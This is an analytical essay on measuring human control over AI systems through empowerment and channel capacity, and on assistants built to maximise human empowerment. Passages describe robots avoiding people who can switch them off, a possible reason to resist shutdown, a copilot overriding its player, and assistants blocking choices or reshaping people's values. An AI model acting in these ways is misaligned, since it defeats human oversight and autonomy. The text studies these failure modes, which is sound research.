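| 1 | Rejects half the time | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

With one version, all the control comes from approval, as it should. With seven, the split depends heavily on how the person behaves, even though their options are the same in all four rows.

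Empowerment uses the distribution that maximises the total, which fixes the numbers but produces an odd result. This distribution makes all $k+1$ outcomes equally likely, so the more versions there are, the less often the imaginary person rejects the plan. With 1,000 versions, the on–off part is 0.01 bits out of 9.97, although the veto works every time.

The same oddity affects a veto, which adds fewer bits when there are more versions to choose from. Giving someone the power to refuse all $k$ versions raises their empowerment by $\log_2\frac{k+1}{k}$ bits, which is 1 bit for one version, 0.19 bits for seven, and 0.0014 bits for 1,000. If a person had seven versions and a veto, and an assistant replaced the veto with an eighth version, their empowerment would stay at 3 bits. With a ninth version it would rise to 3.17 bits. Many people would consider that a bad trade, particularly if they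 disliked all nine.

The person with seven versions is better described by two separate capacities, 1 bit of control over whether the plan happens and 2.81 bits over its form if it does. These add up to more than the total capacity of 3 bits because no single pattern of behaviour achieves both maxima. Without the veto, the person would have 0 and 2.81 bits, or 0 and 3 if an eighth version replaced it. With the replacement, the total is still 3 bits, so only the separate capacities show that the veto is gone.

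Even this pair of numbers depends on what counts as "the plan". For the tunnelling machine with seven chances to stop it, the split is again 0.54 and 2.46 bits, because the seven stopping times count as seven versions of the plan. Whether control over timing is steering or a more flexible veto is a matter of definition that the formula doesn't resolve. For three unrelated plans, $Y$ could record the fate of only the first, which gives 1 bit of on–off control and 2 bits of apparent steering. If $Y$ records the fate of all three, there are 3 bits of on–off control and no steering.

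### Switches and dials in the philosophy of causation

Philosophers of biology have worked on a very similar problem, which they call causal specificity. In 2010, James Woodward illustrated it with a radio. The on–off switch determines whether anything comes out, while the tuning dial gives fine-grained control over what comes out when the radio is on. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, makes the same contrast between a toggle switch and a light dimmer. He quotes Woodward's definition, in which a highly specific cause has many possible states that correspond nearly one to one with many states of the effect.

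Griffiths and colleagues measure a cause's specificity as the mutual information between the cause and its effect when somebody sets the cause from outside. Empowerment maximises this same quantity. The probabilities chosen for the settings of each cause can reverse which of two causes is more specific.

Weber describes an example from Griffiths and colleagues, the fruit-fly gene *DSCAM*. Cells copy the gene into RNA and then splice the copy, cutting and rejoining it in any of 38,016 ways, each leading to a different protein. Griffiths and colleagues calculated that splicing has 15.2 bits of specificity for the protein in a population of brain cells. The DNA has 0 bits because it is the same in all of those cells. It would score much higher if one counted the sequences it could have had.

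Weber discusses three ways of choosing the probabilities, and they match choices that arise in measuring human control:

| Variation that counts | Weber's assessment | Counterpart for a human with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| What actually occurs in some population | Changes with the population, which makes comparisons difficult | Effective empowerment, which is zero for someone who never uses the veto |
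| Everything physically possible | Admits "mad" possibilities, such as changing the genetic code after every step in building a protein | Capacity over every action the person could physically take |
| What normal biological processes could produce | The most meaningful | Capacity over the actions the person could realistically take |

Weber also objects that Griffiths and colleagues set out to use the variants' actual frequencies but, lacking data, assumed that all the variants were equally common. Many of the 38,016 may be rare, which would lower the figure.

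The last row of the table seems the most useful for human oversight, but the standard definition of empowerment does not include it. Suppose a safety officer has the formal right to stop a launch but would lose their job for using it. Their control is one bit when measured as capacity, but zero when measured from the records of past launches if nobody has ever stopped one. Deciding whether they have a real veto requires judging which actions are open to a person in that position, which neither number measures.

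Assuming that all actions are equally likely is also not neutral, because the result depends on how many actions have the same effect. On a control panel with ten buttons that approve a plan and one that rejects it, pressing each button equally often gives 0.44 bits, because the plan goes ahead ten times out of eleven. The capacity is 1 bit, which a person reaches by rejecting half the time. Adding more approve buttons would lower the first figure but not the capacity.

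Biologists also distinguish permissive from instructive causes, which is closer still to approval and steering. A protein may trigger the growth of a whole body part whose form the cells have already determined, in which case it permits the growth without instructing it. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction (2019)* argues that telling the two apart takes two measures, mutual information and a causal form of "variation of information". The ordinary form of the latter adds up what each variable leaves unknown about the other:

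$$H(A \mid S) + H(S \mid A)$$

Suppose a person approves a plan half the time, and whenever they do, an assistant picks one of seven versions at random. The mutual information between the person's action and the outcome is 1 bit, the same as for a plan with only one version. But knowing the person's action still leaves 1.40 bits of uncertainty about the outcome on average, whereas with a single version it leaves none. This remaining uncertainty comes from something other than the person's approval settling the details. It falls to zero if the assistant always picks the same version, even though the assistant still chooses the details, because the outcome is then fully predictable from the approval.

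### What the choice is about

A veto over whether a country goes to war carries at most 1 bit. Choosing a background colour on an ordinary computer screen, which can show 16.8 million colours, carries 24 bits. If a person had both powers and lost the veto, their empowerment would fall from 25 bits to 24, a loss of 4%. Measuring on–off control and steering separately still doesn't capture how much a decision matters, because a veto over a war and a veto over a lunch order both count as 1 bit of on–off control and no steering.

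Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a case where this leads to the wrong decision. An assistant can connect a person to a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person wants, or to controls that let them achieve any one of four goals. Over three steps, the person with the board can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits. With the useful controls, they can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. An assistant comparing empowerment would favour the useless board by more than 5 bits, and the gap would grow without limit as switches or steps were added.

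An analyst could leave trivial variables out of the state. If the state records only whether there is a war, the veto has 1 bit and the colour picker has none. This works, but the analyst must decide what matters before measuring anything. That decision is also hard to make for an assistant with general duties, since a screen colour may matter a great deal to a designer.

A choice between two courses of action never carries more than 1 bit, however many people it affects or however long its effects last. Another response, looking further ahead, does not raise this limit, even though a war changes far more of the future than a colour does. The two futures differ in more ways over a longer horizon, but the person still has only two to choose from.

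Empowerment can reflect the stakes indirectly, through how much of it people have afterwards. A war that kills people or destroys their cities leaves them with fewer options, and an assistant that took later empowerment into account would count this against the war. But later empowerment does not distinguish between two futures that leave people equally empowered, even if people would hate one of them.

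### How fast a person can choose

The limit on the war veto is an instance of a general ceiling:

$$I(A;S) \le H(A) \le \log_2|\mathcal{A}|$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. No assistant can raise a person's influence above the information in their actions, just as the assistant in the room with four doors could not raise the human's influence above 2.32 bits.

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, reviewed almost a century of measurements and put that rate at about 10 bits per second. In their main example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this amounts to choosing among about 1,000 strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second.

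Other activities give similar figures. One record-holder in blindfolded Rubik's cube solving took in the cube's 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds of study, or 11.8 bits per second. Professional players of the strategy game *StarCraft* manage about 10 and strong *Tetris* players about 7. Laboratory tests in which people respond to one of several signals give about 5.

These rates count only differences that matter to the task. A typist who hits a key slightly harder produces the same letter, so Zheng and Meister treat the extra force as noise. The rates also reflect what people can do in practice, which can be well below what the equipment allows. A 32-key keyboard struck ten times a second could in principle carry 50 bits per second, but typists can't reach that because they slow down sharply when typing random characters. An empowerment calculation that treated every sequence of keystrokes as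 available at full speed would overstate the typist's control by a factor of about five.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure of 10 is contested. Part of the disagreement is over what to include. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The conscious tasks seem the relevant ones for someone supervising a machine, unless the machine responds to that person's balance and posture.

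Speech is a harder case, because Zheng and Meister's own table includes an estimate of 39 bits per second across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how predictable each word was in recorded English conversations and found 13 bits per second. Its estimate is an upper bound if people predict each other better than the model did. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which analyses how people and AI agents work together, takes about 20 as the practical limit for speaking to an agent. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so the estimates imply:

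| Basis of the estimate | Bits per second | Bits in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to signals in a laboratory | 5 | 144,000 |
| Typing | 10 | 288,000 |
| Conversational English | 13 | 374,000 |
| Speech limit in *Leverage Laws* | 20 | 576,000 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | 1.12 million |

The dispute changes the daily total by a factor of about eight, which matters little when the system makes thousands of times more decisions than a person can.

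A direct connection to the brain might raise the rate, but probably not in proportion to improvements in the hardware. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that better implants can reduce errors and bypass slow muscles, but people may still need time to form and confirm each new intention. Jiang also says that nobody has measured how fast intentions form in the brain, so the internal rate could be higher.

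### Supervising a system that decides faster

Suppose an AI system makes ten million yes/no decisions in a day. Settling each one separately takes one bit if both answers are equally likely, so 288,000 bits from a person would settle 2.9% of them.

The person is in a much better position if they agree with nearly everything. If they would overrule one decision in a thousand, their verdicts contain only 0.0114 bits per decision, or about 114,000 bits for all 10 million decisions. At 10 bits per second, they could name the exceptions in an efficient code in a little over three hours. Clicking "approve" or "reject" on every decision, at one click a second, would take 116 days without sleep. The person therefore has far more control in a day if the system lets them list exceptions.

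But they have to find the ten thousand exceptions first. A twenty-word description of each decision would contain roughly 100 bits. Zheng and Meister list reading speeds of 28 to 45 bits per second, so even at the fastest rate the descriptions would take about 770 working days to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the supervisor must also keep an accurate picture of what the agent is doing, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its consequences, while pursuing their own goal. Attention and judgment probably limit most oversight more than the number of bits needed to express a verdict.

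Having another AI system do the checking helps only if somebody can trust that system. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when a person remains accountable, each delegated check needs its own check, and the last one falls to a human reviewer with limited capacity. Better accuracy doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because people are especially likely to miss rare errors. In the paper's example, an agency's applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

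Summaries reduce how much a person has to read, but they also reduce control. A person who reads one summary of 1,000 decisions and approves or rejects the whole batch has at most 1 bit of control over it and cannot reject only the decision they object to. *Leverage Laws* treats communication to the person and communication from the person separately. A person can take in far more per second from a good diagram than from prose, but the diagram doesn't increase the rate at which they can reply.

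A summary can also leave the veto intact but make it useless. Suppose half of all plans have a serious defect that the summary neither mentions nor hints at. A reviewer who approves plans by tossing a coin has 1 bit of effective empowerment, since the verdict determines whether each plan goes ahead. A reviewer who could see the defect and rejected exactly the defective plans would also have 1 bit. But the mutual information between the defect and the verdict is 0 for the first reviewer and 1 bit for the second. This mutual information can never exceed the information about the defect in what the reviewer saw.

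*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) applies similar reasoning to people who give feedback for training AI systems. It models each person as two channels in series, where limited cognitive capacity is often the bottleneck on how much information about values gets through. Empowerment measures only the last part, from the person's action to the world, so it is not evidence that the action was well informed.

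General instructions have the most effect per bit. A person who chooses between "ask before deleting anything" and "delete whatever you like" supplies 1 bit, and that bit may change the result of a million later decisions. The ceiling limits how many patterns of decisions a person can choose among, but a single choice can affect any number of decisions. Ordinary language works the same way. Jiang notes that a short sentence can convey a lot because speaker and listener already share a language, a history and a situation, so the speaker supplies only what is new.

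*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) estimates that for a task with $E$ decisions, a person has to specify only roughly $\nu E$ bits, where $\nu$ is the novel fraction of the task. These bits are the part of the person's intention that the agent cannot infer from what the two already share. If each of the ten million decisions involved 1 bit of intention and the agent could infer 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 bits would take under three hours to type. If it could infer 90%, the remaining million would take three and a half working days.

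The inferred decisions may match what the person wants, but they add to the person's empowerment only if a different instruction would have changed them. Checking that the agent followed the instruction also still takes a lot of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* argues that meaningful verification requires inspecting at least some fraction of the output, so the work grows with the number of decisions. A person who trusts the agent more can inspect a smaller fraction, but needs experience of the agent's work to know how much trust it deserves. The paper assumes that the experience required also grows with the size of the task.

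## Assistants that maximise human empowerment instead of an inferred reward

Most research on AI assistance has tried to make assistants better at guessing what a person wants, since a correct guess spares the person the work of spelling it out. A smaller body of work tries to avoid guessing by having assistants act to increase the person's empowerment and leave the person to decide how to use it.

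### Inferring what the person wants

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and estimates the reward that would explain it. It usually assumes that people choose better actions more often, though not always:

$$P(a_h \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,\,a_h)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_g(s,\,a')}}$$

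Here $Q_g(s, a_h)$ is the future reward that a person with goal $g$ can expect after taking action $a_h$ in situation $s$. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and at large $\beta$ they nearly always pick the best action. Researchers call a person whose choices follow this model Boltzmann-rational. The assistant gives each candidate goal a starting probability and updates it after every action it sees.

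In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows. The assistant does well by learning what the human wants and acting on it.

An assistant that is uncertain about a person's goal has a reason to accept a veto. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth -10. On average, going ahead is worth 2, doing nothing is worth 0, and letting the person decide is worth 6 if they can recognise and stop a bad plan. The assistant loses this reason once it is sure of the goal, even if it is mistaken.

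An assistant that infers a person's goal can easily become confident in the wrong one. Suppose it considers only goals A and B, and the person is walking to C. If each step they take has probability 0.4 for someone heading to B and 0.1 for someone heading to A, three steps make the assistant 98% confident in B. *AvE* gives the example of a robot that operates four doors and opens the wrong one for this reason. The assistant's model of behaviour can also be wrong, since people make systematic mistakes that the formula above does not describe. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid learning people's actual goals because, they argue, preferences change, behaviour doesn't uniquely identify them, and predictions of them are always uncertain.

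### Helping without a goal

The robot with the four doors could instead open the doors that give the person the most places to go. One door is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. If the robot opens one of those two and the remaining door, the person can reach every available destination, including C, and the robot doesn't have to infer where they are going.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) bases its general argument on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same intermediate things, such as resources and survival. AI safety researchers usually treat this as a danger, because an AI system might seek those things for itself. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose that it seek them for someone else. They rely on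 a 2019 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that if one action leads to a copy of everything another action leads to, plus more, then for most reward functions the first action is more likely to be the best one.

That supports giving people options when nothing is known about their goals, but the argument is weaker when much is known, because "most reward functions" includes a vast number that no human has ever had.

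### Three capacities in place of Asimov's laws

In 1942 the novelist Isaac Asimov imagined robots bound by three laws: don't harm people or let them come to harm, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that robots can't reliably apply a word like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. They propose three channel capacities that need no language:

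| Quantity | Input of the channel | Output of the channel | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Human's actions | Human's sensors | Protecting the human |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Human's actions | Robot's sensors | Responding to the human |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions | Robot's sensors | Protecting itself |

The robot works out how each of its possible actions would change these capacities and takes the action with the best result. In one simulation, the robot had no rules about lasers or personal space. A laser blocked a person's way but could not hurt the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, but only when the person was close enough to walk through the gap. It was low when the robot stood right beside the person, because the robot got in their way.

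Transfer empowerment keeps the robot where the person can affect it. It also rewards consistency, because a gesture carries information about the robot's movements only if the robot responds to it the same way each time. The person can then learn which gestures work as commands. But like the box that always turned the coin over, a robot that reliably did the opposite of each command would score just as well as an obedient one.

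The three capacities can conflict. In another simulation, a safety mechanism switched the robot off when a person came too close. Near that distance, transfer empowerment rose because the person could stop the robot by stepping towards it, and robot empowerment fell for the same reason. A robot that gave its own empowerment too much weight would avoid anyone able to switch it off. Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a computer game they used to test these ideas. A companion character avoided standing in front of the player, who could shoot it, until the researchers had it assume that the player would do nothing to kill it.

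Salge and Polani rejected a strict order of priority like Asimov's because some small gain in human empowerment is nearly always available, so the other two quantities would never count. The game used a weighted sum instead, and the companion saved itself first, let the player take minor damage and then killed the player's attackers. This was probably good for the player, who still had a companion afterwards, but the weights were arbitrary. Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough over a long horizon, since a destroyed or unresponsive robot can't help anyone later. The same reasoning would give a robot a reason to resist shutdown whenever it predicted that people would have fewer options without it. Salge and Polani do not claim that the three quantities amount to a complete ethics for robots.

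### AvE and the spread of end states

These simulations were small enough to calculate capacity directly. In *AvE*, Yuqing Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn while a real person used it, so they needed something faster. They added a bonus to whatever other reward the assistant had:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much empowerment counts. Their program simulates a few random action sequences from the current state and uses the variance of the final states, a measure of how far apart they lie, as a proxy for empowerment.

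Variance is a crude substitute for capacity. Suppose someone can reach only two points, at −10 and +10. The variance is 100 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If they could stop at any whole number from −10 to +10, the variance would fall to 37 and the empowerment would rise to 4.4 bits. Someone blown around by the wind also has a large variance but no control. Du and colleagues say that the method assumes noise that is weak and the same everywhere.

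They first compared empowerment with goal inference on a grid. A simulated human stood hemmed in by blocks too heavy to move and walked towards a goal whenever a path was open. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. Each entry below gives the share of 100 trials in which the human arrived, with the average number of steps in the successful ones:

| Assistant | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
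|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximises the variance substitute | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

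With a short, correct list of goals, inference was as reliable as empowerment and nearly twice as fast in the centre. It failed up to half the time when the list was wrong or very long. In each failure, the assistant put a block on top of the goal and the human stopped beside it. Because the human was no longer moving, the assistant learned nothing more. The simulated human had no way to complain, as a real person probably would have.

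Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's inputs. It earned reward for landing in the right place but couldn't see where that was. Each person flew 50 attempts with a copilot trained on this reward alone and 50 with one that also received the variance bonus. The success rate was 17% with the plain copilot and 33% with the bonus. The copilot with the bonus had learned to steady and slow the craft without being programmed to.

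This is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it gave them more control. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Some reported that the craft was steadier but that they had less control over the side thrusters. The bonus could not distinguish the player's control from the copilot's, because both flew the same craft and the variance measured where the craft could go, regardless of who was flying it.

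The result also depended on the weight given to empowerment. The researchers tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. Empowerment is higher in the air because the craft loses its freedom to move once it lands.

### Preserving another agent's choices

*AvE* needs a simulator to try out what the human might do. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn only by watching. They call the agent receiving help the leader and offer three estimates of how much choice it has:

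- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, $H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, $H(\pi_L(a \mid s_t))$, where $\pi_L$ is the leader's policy.

The assistant maximises the discounted sum of one of these over time. The formula for entropic choice holds the assistant's actions fixed, because the assistant could otherwise add entropy just by moving at random.

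All three depend on how the leader behaves, so they are closer to effective empowerment than to capacity. In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and its later state. Immediate choice takes little compute, but an assistant that maximised it would favour situations in which the leader had no strong preference. With five moves available, a leader who is equally likely to take any of them scores 2.32 bits. A leader who knows where to go and takes the best move 96% of the time, with the rest split equally among the other four, scores 0.32 bits.

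The approach still worked well in small games. In one, the leader could reach a reward only if the assistant stood on a switch that held a door open, and the assistant learned to do so without knowing about the reward. Across three kinds of game, the assistants did about as well as ones trained directly on the leader's success, and sometimes better. But when the reward lay at the end of a narrow tunnel, an assistant with a short planning horizon blocked the entrance, because a leader in a tunnel has few places to go. An assistant with a longer horizon stepped aside.

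### Learning empowerment from contrastive representations

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues set out to make the approach work where random simulation breaks down, as it does with images or many objects. Their method is called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. The assistant maximises the human's effective empowerment, added up over time:

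$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_h, \pi_r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_{h,t};\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s^+$ is a state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely. The sum matters because the assistant may need several steps to move an obstacle before the human gains anything. A version that considered only the current step did far worse.

ESR estimates the mutual information with the contrastive method already described for EELMA. It learns three representations, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from its input:

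- $\phi(s, a_r, a_h)$ represents the situation together with both agents' actions.
- $\phi'(s, a_r)$ represents the situation and the assistant's action, without the human's.
- $\psi(g)$ represents a possible future state $g$.

The inner products of $\phi$ and $\phi'$ with $\psi(g)$ correspond to EELMA's two scores, with and without the human's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between them:

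$$r = \big(\phi(s, a_r, a_h) - \phi'(s, a_r)\big)^{\top} \psi(g) \;\approx\; \log \frac{P(g \mid s, a_r, a_h)}{P(g \mid s, a_r)} + \text{constant}$$

The logarithm is 2 bits if the human's action made the future that followed four times as likely, and 0 if that future was equally likely whatever the human did. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

The full procedure repeats four steps:

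1. The human and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happened.
2. It updates the three representations on the stored experience.
3. It uses them to calculate the assistant's reward.
4. It improves the assistant's policy by reinforcement learning.

The program never estimates what the human wants to achieve, but it needs to see the human's actions, which a real assistant often can't see. It also has to learn by trial and error alongside the person it is helping.

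### A link between empowerment and reward

Myers and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this helps people get what they want. They assume a Boltzmann-rational human whose reward function comes at random from some distribution, and write $J$ for the average reward the human achieves, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

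where $e \approx 2.718$ and the information is in natural units (1 bit is 0.69 of them). Rearranged, $J \ge (e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$, so empowerment puts a floor under the human's reward. With $\beta = 5$, raising $\mathcal{E}$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the floor from 0.38 to 0.54.

The reward can fall even when the floor rises. In that example, $J$ could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while the assistant increased $\mathcal{E}$, and the theorem would still hold. The floor also drops as people become more rational, because $\beta$ is in the denominator. A human whom the assistant carries to their goal may have a reward near 1 and empowerment of 0.

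The proof has three steps. First, where the human and assistant spend their time in the far future depends on what the human wants and no longer on where they started. Second, an action now can therefore carry information about the far future only to the extent that it reveals the human's goal. Third, a Boltzmann-rational human's actions reveal their goal only if some actions are worth noticeably more to them than others, which limits the information to $(\beta J/e)^2$. In this limit, the action and the future are linked because the human's goal shapes both, so the quantity in the theorem is closer to a measure of what the action reveals about that goal than to a measure of the action's effect on the future.

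Each of the assumptions rules out something important:

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Rewards are spread uniformly over all states | Wants that most people share, such as avoiding injury. Other distributions need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. |
| Every state remains reachable | Death, irreversible damage and any commitment that can't be undone. |
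| The horizon is very long | Assistants that look only a little way ahead. The standard gridworld assistant used $\gamma = 0.9$, an average of nine steps. |

Myers and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, the theorem is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. It shows that the two goals can align in a world where nothing is irreversible and people might want anything, but those assumptions are least true of human lives in the cases where an assistant could do the most harm.

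### Results in the gridworld and the kitchen

The first experiments used the blocks-and-goal grid from *AvE*. With two blocks, ESR and AvE reached similar scores, but ESR learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR scored much higher, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The harder test was *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by preparing dishes. The human was a program trained to imitate recorded human play. The average scores were:

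| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens, beating the random assistant by between 21% and 40%. Reward inference did far worse than random in the Cramped Room and about the same elsewhere, so what this version inferred was of little use. ESR therefore beat one weak implementation of reward inference, which is not enough to show that empowerment works better than inference in general. Unlike a present-day assistant, the program could not ask the human what they were making.

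In one episode in the Coordination Ring, the simulated human put an onion into an empty pot, and the ESR assistant, which had been waiting, added another. A different pot was nearly full, and finishing that dish first might have been more efficient. The assistant followed the human because that increased the effect of the human's action.

These are early results from small games, and all of ESR's humans were simulated. Among these methods, only AvE's copilot was tested with real people. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models that help people write code. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that an assistant trained to help one person can take control away from a bystander.

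### Choices that close other choices

The hovering copilot and the assistant that blocked the tunnel have the same problem, which is that people often want things that leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then take far fewer kinds of holiday. They say that nobody wants an assistant that stands in the way of such a decision.

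Salge and Polani use a cliff to illustrate the difference between having an option and using it. An agent that maximises its own empowerment may prefer a place where it could jump off, since that is one more thing it could do, but it won't jump. The same reasoning becomes paternalistic when an assistant maximises a person's empowerment, because the assistant values the person having the option but is against their using it.

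One might hope that these two effects cancel out, because an assistant that blocks a choice also removes an option. A small calculation shows when they do. Suppose a person can choose each year among four ways of life, all of them reversible, or enter a monastery for good and have no further choices. With the monastery available they have $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits a year until they enter it and 0 afterwards. If the assistant bars the way, they have 2 bits a year for ever. Let $p$ be the chance each year that they would enter. The discounted totals are

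$$\frac{2.32}{1-\gamma(1-p)} \;\;\text{with the monastery open,} \qquad \frac{2}{1-\gamma} \;\;\text{with it barred.}$$

Leaving the option open is better only if $p$ is below 1.8% at $\gamma = 0.9$, or below 0.16% at $\gamma = 0.99$. The assistant therefore leaves the option open only to people who are very unlikely to take it, and the limit gets stricter as the assistant looks further ahead.

Discounting the future more heavily therefore relaxes the restriction, but it makes the assistant short-sighted. Suppose a student has 4 bits of empowerment a year now, and a three-year course would cut that to 2 while it lasts and then raise it to 6 permanently. An assistant supports the course only if $\gamma$ is above 0.79. No value of $\gamma$ makes it support a choice that reduces empowerment from the start and never raises it above its original level. If having a child takes a couple from 4 bits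 to 3 for eighteen years, their total discounted empowerment is lower at every discount rate. Discounting can distinguish good investments in later freedom from bad ones, but many of the commitments people care about most are not investments of this kind.

Another reply is to constrain the assistant, for example by forbidding it to block anything a person has explicitly chosen. This would stop it from locking the gate on the would-be monk, but not from arguing against the monastery every evening or quietly failing to book the train. A rule that covered those too would have to define legitimate influence, which empowerment doesn't do. Keeping the weight on empowerment small, as AvE did, is a softer constraint. But Du and colleagues could find a good weight because they knew that the pilots wanted to land, and an assistant with general duties has no such measure of success for choosing the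 weight.

The remaining reply is to bring back goal inference. Du and colleagues suggest hybrids, noting that their inferring assistant could have rescued the stranded human by switching to maximising empowerment, because it would then have moved the block off the goal. An assistant could also start by keeping the person's options open and switch to helping with the inferred goal once it is confident that they have decided, which would solve the hovering problem. Recognising that someone has decided may be easier than inferring their whole reward function, particularly if the assistant can ask. But it is still inference, and an assistant that wrongly concludes that someone has decided may help them do something they can't undo.

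### Is empowerment almost all we need?

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), published on the forum LessWrong, is the boldest defence of this approach. Cannell argues that a safe AI system does not need a detailed model of human values, because more health, knowledge, wealth and time help people get whatever they want in the long run. He argues that as the planning horizon grows, the best plans for almost any set of values become similar, and empowerment measures what they have in common. He thinks the values that don't fit this pattern are the most likely to change, so building them into a powerful system could be disastrous.

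Charlie Steiner replied that an assistant of this kind takes no account of what a person wants power *for*, and would even work against their using it, since using power often uses it up. Its easiest solution might be to persuade people to want power for its own sake, after which their original values would no longer matter. Another commenter compared an AI system that spends Monday gathering resources to give to somebody on Tuesday with one that spends Monday brainwashing them into being hungrier for power. Both leave the person more empowered from Tuesday on, and it is unclear how the formula would distinguish between them.

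Cannell answered that a system more capable than humans would find it more effective to create wealth for people than to remake them. He also argued that the system would have to preserve a person's identity for their empowerment to mean anything. Preserving identity helps only if "identity" includes what the person cares about, and then somebody has to specify which of their values count. But he also wrote that people's minds might eventually become the limit on their empowerment, and that the system would then seek to change them.

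Several commenters raised the closed-options objection. One mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. JenniferRM asked what the system would do if, after five hundred years of a full life, she decided that was enough. Cannell conceded that it would not want her to give up, and that his argument about converging plans fails for people who want to die. He did not consider this a flaw, because he expects any fully aligned system to prevent suicide. The reply in the thread was that if a person has to overpower or bargain with an AI system to get something they might validly want, they still need corrigibility, the property of accepting human correction. Cannell's essay had called corrigibility unnecessary if human empowerment is already the right target.

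For more everyday cases, such as an expensive dinner, Cannell would use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, hence the "almost" in his title. He thinks short-term wants are much easier to learn. But having a child is not a short-term want, so under this division the system would still judge it by empowerment. Cannell concedes that a system empowering a narrowly defined group of people might try to end reproduction, but says this is less likely if the system's objective extends to humanity in general.

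Another objection is that channel capacity includes control a person would not know how to use. One commenter imagined a box that encrypts whatever a person types and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous channel capacity but no idea what any keystroke would do. Cannell's own example is a string of characters that, typed into the internet today, would give the typist billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts that outcome as achievable, although nobody could work out what to type. Cannell concludes that a usable measure must account for what a person could realistically compute.

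Heitzig and Potham address some of these problems by counting goals instead of states. Their measure adds up a person's chances of attaining each of a wide range of possible goals, given the person's limited rationality and what they know about the AI system's behaviour. The encrypting box would score badly, since a person who can't predict its output can't use it to attain any particular goal. The AI system also maximises the measure only "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the best one, to reduce the risk of over-optimising an imperfect objective.

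The closed-options objection still applies when the measure counts goals. In the simplest version, someone who could attain any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power, but this falls to 0 once they commit to one of the eight, even if they are certain to attain it.

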